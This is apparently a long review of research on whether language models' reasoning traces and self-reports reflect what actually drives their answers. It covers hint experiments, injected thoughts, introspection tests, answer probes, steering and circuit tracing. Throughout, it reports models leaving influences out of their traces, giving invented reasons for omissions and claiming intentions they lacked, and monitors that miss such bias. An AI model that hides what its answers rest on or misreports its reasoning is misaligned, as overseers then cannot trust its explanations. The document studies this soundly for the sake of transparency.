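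Zaman and Srivastava measure the two routes separately. Let P(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer with prompt x and trace c, and let the subscript h mark the hinted versions. Then

indirect effect = P(x, c_h) − P(x, c)

direct effect = P(x_h, c) − P(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, researchers add the hint but keep the original, unhinted trace. If this raised the rate in the invented example from 20% to 30%, the direct effect would be 10 points, not 15. The two effects would then add up to 45 of the 50 points. The other 5 would arise only when the hint and the hinted trace occur together, perhaps because the professor's opinion influences the answer more when the trace already favours B.

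The professor hint's indirect effect, through the trace, was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The metadata mostly affected answers directly, while the black squares mostly affected them through the trace. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata was negative, so the traces the model wrote after seeing the metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

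If a trace ends with "so the answer is B", that sentence alone could make the model choose B, even if the reasons before it had no effect. *Thought Branches* avoids this problem by transferring a trace one sentence at a time. The researchers took 40 questions on which a professor's wrong opinion had swayed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they chose one trace that didn't mention the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the professor's opinion and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

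The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since it wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, as opposed to post-hoc reasoning.

An essay on these experiments, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a sentence that supports B from 5% to 10%, and that many such small changes could lead the model to B. The essay also explains how the model could leave out the hint without intending to deceive. Most sentences in a trace help the model reach an answer, for example by recording an intermediate result or recalling a fact, and mentioning the professor usually doesn't. The model is more likely to mention him when it has doubts and is looking for a reason to change course.

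A manager who knows that the boss favours a candidate may notice more of that candidate's strengths. The manager's decision can still be based on those strengths, even though the boss's preference helped cause it. Similarly, a model's answer can be based on the points in a nudged trace, even if the hint is part of why the model wrote those points and not others. Whether those points justify the answer depends on how good they are and what they leave out.

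A reader who doesn't know about the hint will find this kind of bias hard to spot. In the essay's informal tests, other models were asked to find the flaw in reasoning traces produced with a hint. Even leading models that could easily answer the question often agreed with the faulty reasoning.

*Thought Branches* also planted a less obvious cause by changing only the name on a résumé to suggest that the candidate was a Black woman or a white man. Qwen3-8B then decided whether to offer an interview. Across eight résumés, differences in the content of the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not from transplanted traces, and was statistically significant for only five of the résumés. It still suggests that much of a hidden bias can influence the decision through ordinary-looking remarks in the trace, such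 as that a candidate is overqualified.

### Inserting a thought into the trace

Researchers can also put the cause in the trace itself and then ask the model to explain its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a thought into the trace that he should be left out. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a plausible one gave the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups. They then asked why Einstein was missing, and counted the reply as a disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

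| Model | Item still listed, extreme thought | Item still listed, plausible thought | Disclosed, extreme thought | Disclosed, plausible thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted thought, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the traces clearly affected the answers. When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason, they gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

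Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every list with an inserted thought, which would include lists that still contained Einstein and so gave the model no omission to explain. If DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% includes such cases, it disclosed the plausible thought in about 63% of the lists that omitted the item. The same correction raises its rate for extreme thoughts only to about 7%, so the main result still holds.

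Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. The replies are consistent with that, but the models may instead have been producing the kind of reason people usually give for leaving someone off a list, much as the shoppers cited quality when choosing among identical stockings. Either way, the trace was the better source, because it contained the reason for the omission in plain words and the model's later explanation usually did not.

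### Asking whether a model notices an injected concept

A cause can also be planted in the activations, where no text reveals it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published such experiments in October 2025. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations at one layer while it answered a different question:

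h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the model's list of activations, v is the injected pattern, and α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The influence must also be internal, which rules out a model that infers it is thinking about bread from reading its own repeated mentions of bread. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in this state, and not just be more likely to say "bread". He concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

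At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept, in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In some failures, the concept affected the reply anyway. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Another of Lindsey's tests bears more directly on what an answer is based on. He inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, but its claim to have meant the word was still false.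 People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended choices they hadn't made.

### What the replications found

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. At one setting, the injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain why the same model could pick out which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

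Lindsey found no such tendency in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and got mixed results. With injections at some layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received a thought as to claim that it had received one itself. At layers where it rarely made the claim about another model, it still said it felt as if it had hands in up to 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

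The models were much worse at naming the concept than at detecting an injection. At the best layer for each task, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in no more than 13.9%. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

Models may not even detect that the disturbance is internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection into its activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large could detect injections without any self-monitoring.

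A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that nearly always denied an injection. When a document arguing that AI introspection is possible was added to its prompt, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing an internal pattern associated with refusing requests raised the share that Gemma3-27B reported from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse may therefore also teach it to deny having internal states, whatever those states are.

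*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the largest negative result. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than guesses. But probes trained on the activations of two of the models detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Evidently, the smaller models' activations contained the information, but the models lacked a way to report it.

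These experiments do not establish that a model can report what an ordinary answer is based on. An injected concept is out of place, unlike the 68 (17 × 4) that a model might store while multiplying 17 by 24. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests a possible link between the two cases, because it finds that the components that detect anomalies also report signals that arise without an injection. Researchers could next train a model to report the partial products it uses, then change a stored 68 to 58. If the model's reports are accurate, they would have to change too.

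## Probes that read the answer from activations

Models' reports about their own activations are unreliable. A probe avoids this problem by reading the activations directly. If a probe can predict 408 before a model has written any working for 17 × 24, the model may have had its answer before the trace began.

### How to train and test a probe

To build such a probe, a researcher could give a model thousands of multiplication problems and save its activations at the last token of each question. The researcher would label each saved set with, say, the last digit of the answer that the model went on to give. A linear probe, the simplest kind, then computes a score for each digit k:

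score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

Here h is the list of activations, w(k) is a list of weights and b(k) is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. The probe predicts the digit with the highest score. Training changes only the weights and constants, not the language model.

The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Activations from the same trace tend to be alike, so training on some tokens of a trace and testing on others gives the probe an unfair advantage. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, therefore keep all the activations from one question in the same set.

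For yes-or-no answers, many studies report a probe's AUC instead of its accuracy. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Probes that compute the answer themselves

A probe can predict the right answer even if the model hasn't computed it. The last digit of 17 × 24 depends only on the 7 and the 4, and the activations surely encode both because they are in the prompt. A powerful enough probe could multiply 7 by 4 itself and predict 8.

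Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were studying probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe could only memorise. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

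A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they can overstate how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was unusually bad at learning tasks by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the control task's random tags. Activations do contain the identity of each word, and a random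 tag is little more than a new name for the word.

A probe may also rely on information that is merely correlated with the answer. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises this problem for probes of grammatical category. Similarly, a probe for whether the product of two numbers exceeds 400 could do quite well by reading only the size of the first number. A researcher could expose this with problems such as 81 × 4, where the first number is large but the product is only 324.

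### Following an answer through a trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used probes to find out when reasoning models settle on an answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B four-option questions from MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. At points throughout each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

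- An attention probe read the activations at all the tokens so far. It learned which tokens to weight most heavily, averaged their activations accordingly, and picked an option.
- The researchers cut the trace short and forced the model to answer.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model was heading for, or "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

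On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice well from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the accuracies rose:

gap = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap is 0.6.

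| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The 0.417 is a difference between slopes, not the share of R1's reasoning that was for show. A difference near zero doesn't prove that the probe and the monitor agree, because their slopes would also match if the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout. The GPQA-Diamond result is convincing because the three curves also started close together.

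Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but continues to write as if it weren't. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in B was over 90% from the beginning. "Performative" is a rather loaded word. The monitor had instructions to return "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, and a trace that discusses the options in order won't lean towards one until late, whatever its purpose.

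The attention probe predicted R1's MMLU answers with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace, while a linear probe reached 31.85%, not far above guessing. The linear probe read one token's activations at a time, from anywhere in the trace, so its low accuracy suggests that the model doesn't keep the answer in the same readable form at every token. The information is probably stored at particular tokens, where later tokens can retrieve it through attention. A linear probe can still work if researchers always apply it at the same place, such as the last token before the trace.

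To check that the attention probe wasn't solving the questions itself, the researchers trained another probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, in which the same words appeared in training and testing, so a probe that memorised random tags would score high. Random labels on some questions can't help with new ones, so even a very powerful probe would have scored near chance here. A better reason to trust the result is that MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects, which a small probe could hardly learn from fewer than 5,000 questions. The knowledge must come from the model, though the activations might contain facts that favour B without yet containing a choice of B.

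The researchers also used the probe to stop R1 early. On MMLU, stopping when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% and also kept 97%. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Most of the text was evidently unnecessary for most answers, but some of it may have been needed for the few that early stopping got wrong.

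The abstract also reports that backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the numbers show a weaker contrast. On MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of R1's 522 traces. About 2.0% of the steps in those traces were reconsiderations, realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others.

It is also unclear whether the probe's prediction shifts before or after the model reconsiders in writing. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as likely shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration seemed to come first. These patterns also depended on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead. Individual traces can be clearer. On a question about Python 3, the probe became 90% confident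 in an answer that would have been right for Python 2, then switched when the difference between the versions came up in the trace.

### Where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence p in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

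jump(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1)

They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, excluding those that the models could answer correctly without a trace. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces for one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the questions, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. Much of the text therefore came after the answer had stabilised, even though the questions required reasoning.

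This is different from having the answer before the trace. In "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408. Let me check", the boundary might be the sentence that gives the total. The model could have computed the answer from the written products, and only the check would come after it.

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing some numbers by up to five in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME competition problems.

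| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the later text. When the researchers altered the earlier part, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to find the errors by checking. When they altered the later part, they left the earlier reasoning intact. Changing half the numbers in the later part still changed 28% of the answers, so that text did affect them. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless.

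They also trained attention probes to recognise from the activations when the model had reached its final answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe detected this at or shortly after the boundary in 92% of traces from the kind of problems the probe was trained on. But the training labels came from the forced answers, so the probe shares that method's weaknesses.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared whether nine models had committed to an answer internally with whether their written traces had reached it, using seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the trace as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared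 in its text. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

Much of the disagreement may come from the measures. Li and colleagues tracked the correct answer, which differs from the model's answer when the model is wrong. A trace also counts as having reached the correct answer if it merely mentions that option while listing the choices.

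They classified 58.0% of the mismatches they detected as confabulated steps, which they interpret as text written after the model had committed. But the basic definition, a mismatch during which the internal probability barely changes, would also fit a trace that has already mentioned the answer while the internal probability stays low. 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, the researchers' term for an internal commitment at least two steps ahead of the text. The 58.0% is therefore poor evidence that models usually decide first and write afterwards.

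Li and colleagues have better evidence that some of these steps are idle. Replacing the text of those steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was within chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. They also found that cutting the trace at one of those steps gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting at a random step, but that may only be because those steps tend to come later, when more of the reasoning is done.

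### Decodable but unused

A model can hold information that it doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model picked the wrong value from its prompt. A probe could still read the right value from the last layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much the information affects the model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its predictions changed. The size of the change was unrelated to how well a probe could read the information.

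Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations for the objects, yet replacing those activations changed the models' answers. In the last layer, probes could read the count easily, but replacing the activations had no effect. A probe's failure to find 68 is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

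Even when some of the information a probe reads affects the model's output, most of it may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of simpler patterns called features, and ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

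Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared features did. A researcher who watched only the probe could therefore think that an intervention had changed the model's answer when it had mostly changed the probe's reading.

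### Steering an answer found before the trace

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can push the activations along the probe's direction. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five Gemma and Qwen models that had up to 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. For each task, the researchers took the activations at the last token before the trace and subtracted the average for "no" from the average for "yes":

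w = mean("yes") − mean("no")

They then scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed in the direction of w.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Logical deduction was also the task on which writing a trace helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. It makes sense, then, that the answer was harder to read from the activations before the model wrote the trace.

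The researchers then added a multiple of w to the activations while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding equally large vectors in random directions orthogonal to w, especially in the larger models. The comparison matters because any large enough disturbance can make a model guess, and guessing changes about half of yes-or-no answers.

One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then judged a sentence about him taking a free throw to be plausible. Other traces had true premises but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Cox and colleagues regard the invented premises as a sign that steering changed the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. But an automatic judge found incoherent reasoning, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, in 108 of 200 sampled flipped answers.

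Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar test on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. A linear probe could predict the decision before the first token of the trace, with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of questions. The probe may have relied partly on correlated information, because some questions offered no tools, which makes the decision easy to predict.

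At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and whether it pushed the model towards or away from using a tool. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. When a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the unsteered Qwen model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model justified setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two automatic judges labelled the traces from cases where steering Qwen towards a tool had flipped its decision. They agreed on a label in 58 cases, and in 53 of those the label was that the trace had invented support for the new decision.

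Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the models decide first and rationalise afterwards. One of their results suggests a larger role for the trace. On the same benchmark, the strongest steering towards using a tool flipped 62% of Qwen's decisions when it wrote a trace but only 29% when it didn't. If the trace only justified a decision already made, the two rates should have been similar. The steering may have influenced each sentence of the trace a little, as a hint does in nudged reasoning, though the longer responses also gave the researchers more tokens to steer.

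A successful steering test shows that the direction can affect the answer, which a probe alone can't. It leaves several questions open:

- Both studies continued to steer while the model wrote, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered the tokens of the final answer. The effect may therefore not have come from a decision that the model made before the trace. Steering only the last token of the question would be a better test.
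- The direction may represent something broader than the answer. For anachronisms, w was related to words such as "impossible". In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from true to false but only 4 the other way, so it produced a general lean towards "false".
- A large push shows what the activations could do, not what they did in the original run. Removing the information, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model needed it.

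A failed steering test is also inconclusive. Cox and colleagues tried their method on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. They could predict its answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect. They suspect that reasoning models rely more on their traces. They may also have steered along the wrong direction, since *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cautions that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering.

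Mehrafarin and Konstas ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks with a reasoning trace, then copied activations from single tokens of the trace into a run in which the model had to answer directly. About 17% of Llama's copied activations and 28% of Qwen's produced the correct answer. For each question, they then combined the successful and unsuccessful activations into a direction and turned the direct run's last activations towards it. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it used a trace.

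This doesn't mean that Llama's activations already contained 85% of the answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to choose which activations to include, from about 200 tokens per question. On a yes-or-no question, some of those activations would probably succeed by luck. A single direction averaged over each task left accuracy at 46%, so whatever helped was specific to each question. It wasn't always the answer itself, because on some arithmetic problems the model still wrote a few short steps before answering.

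### What an early answer shows about its basis

Suppose a model has computed the products 340 and 68 internally, and a probe can read 408 before the trace starts. The trace didn't cause that early 408, but it may still be a faithful account of the answer's basis if the model writes down the same products it used internally. Post-hoc reasoning can be accurate, just as a pupil can accurately explain a sum after doing it in their head.

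The written working might have no effect on the answer, put the earlier calculation into words, or check it. These possibilities would lead to different results if a researcher planted an error in the text or changed the model's stored answer from 68 to 58 before the trace began.

| Role of the working | After an error in the text | After changing the stored 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Answer stays 408 | Answer becomes 398, but the working still has 68 |
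| Expresses the calculation | Answer stays 408 | Answer becomes 398, and the working has 58 |
| Checks the answer | Model corrects the error or reconsiders 408 | Working has 68, and the model may return to 408 |

Boppana and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because they recorded when the answer was readable but didn't change the activations. Their Python example looks like a check that worked, but the probe's reading and the text could both have resulted from some other internal change. The replacement test by Li and colleagues comes closer, because it shows that the final answer didn't depend on the particular text they replaced. So that text wasn't an essential check at those steps, but it could have had either of the other roles.

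The best evidence that reasoning traces affect answers comes from a simpler test by Cox and colleagues. On the anachronism questions, their probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote its trace, and replacing the trace with dots changed only 2% to 14% of answers. But substituting a trace that implied the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of answers, so the early answers were evidently provisional. Early answers were harder to change on questions about social behaviour, where a misleading trace changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

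Scalena and colleagues could test more directly whether the model checks its answer after the commitment boundary by planting an error before the boundary and letting the model write the rest of the trace. If the model found the error and recovered the right answer, the later text would have affected the answer, even though it usually leaves it unchanged.

None of these studies can show whether the working expresses an earlier calculation, because a probe for the final answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. To test this, a researcher would have to trace the model's internal steps to find where it stores the 68, change that value, and compare the new answer with the new working.

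## Tracing and changing the internal computation

To find where a model stores the partial product 68 when it multiplies 17 by 24, a researcher can copy activations from another problem, such as 19 × 24, where the partial products are 380 and 76 and the answer is 456. The researcher takes the activations at one layer and one token of the run on 19 × 24, puts them in the same place in the run on 17 × 24, and lets the model finish. If the answer becomes 416, which is 340 + 76, that place evidently held the second partial product. If it becomes 456, the copied activations carried more than the second partial product, and if it stays at 408, they made no difference.

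Researchers call this activation patching. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes its best-known use, a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues looked for the place where the language model GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. The experiment had three stages:

- The model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researchers saved its activations.
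- They ran it again but corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris".
- They repeated the corrupted run, restoring the saved activations in one place at a time, and recorded which places brought "Paris" back.

The last layer at the final token mattered most, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. A layer in the middle of the network mattered second most. When researchers retrained that layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more than one sentence, but it affected less than a change in a person's belief about the tower would.

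Patching tests a researcher's existing guess one fact at a time, so it helps less when nobody knows which intermediate steps to look for.

### Drawing the paths to an answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding the steps in a model's computation without guessing them first. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the paths by which the parts of a prompt lead to one output token.

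1. *Find features.* A single unit in a network usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks from a much larger set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Many of the resulting features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. *Build a replacement model.* The features take the place of the feed-forward blocks, while the attention blocks stay. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's first choice of next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or found easy.
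3. *Correct it for one prompt.* The researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and hold attention fixed at its original pattern. On that prompt, the output now matches exactly.
4. *Draw the graph.* Each feature t receives the sum of the contributions from earlier features s:

   input(t) = sum over s of a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how active feature s is, and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to t. If "Texas" has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.5.
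5. *Prune it.* Removing weak nodes typically cuts the total number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand.
6. *Test it on the original model.* The researchers suppress a group of features, or swap it for another group, and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the exact match in step 3 is very little evidence that the replacement works like the model. The error nodes would produce that match even if the two worked quite differently, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point and differ from it everywhere else.

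### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

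In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but Dallas also connected directly to Austin. The researchers then changed groups of features in Haiku itself.

| Change | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

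The California result is the most informative. Any large disturbance might have stopped Haiku from writing "Austin", but it would be very unlikely to make Haiku write the capital of the state the researchers had put in. This is the internal counterpart of changing a written 68 to 58 and getting exactly 398. The California result also shows that the shortcut from Dallas was not strong enough to keep the answer at Austin once the Texas step had changed. Both routes contributed in the original run, so on a causal account Haiku may have had two bases for its answer.

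In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of bile-duct or gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis represented in its activations. In the original run, Haiku explained after answering that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, so its explanation named the diagnosis that had produced the answer.

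### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku's account of its arithmetic was less accurate. It gave 95 for 36 + 59, and when the researchers asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

The graph showed two parallel paths and no such carrying. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to an estimate near 92. On the other, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activated features for a total ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. This method of adding is sound if the estimate is off by less than five.

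The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as when Haiku had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku wrote 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does addition and that the model has not just memorised 36 + 59.

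Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from the explanations people write, and separately learned to add by whatever method training produced. Its account was a post hoc justification in Wittgenstein's sense, since the steps do lead to 95 by accepted rules. The account was also partly true, because Haiku did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. The graph doesn't support the claim that Haiku carried a digit, but it can't rule that out because it leaves out much of the computation.

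Since Haiku gave this explanation only after answering, the example says little about reasoning traces, although people often cite it as if it did.

### Three traces, three sources

The same study did examine traces that came before the answer. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The graph showed that it computed this from the square root of 64, so the trace was faithful on this point.

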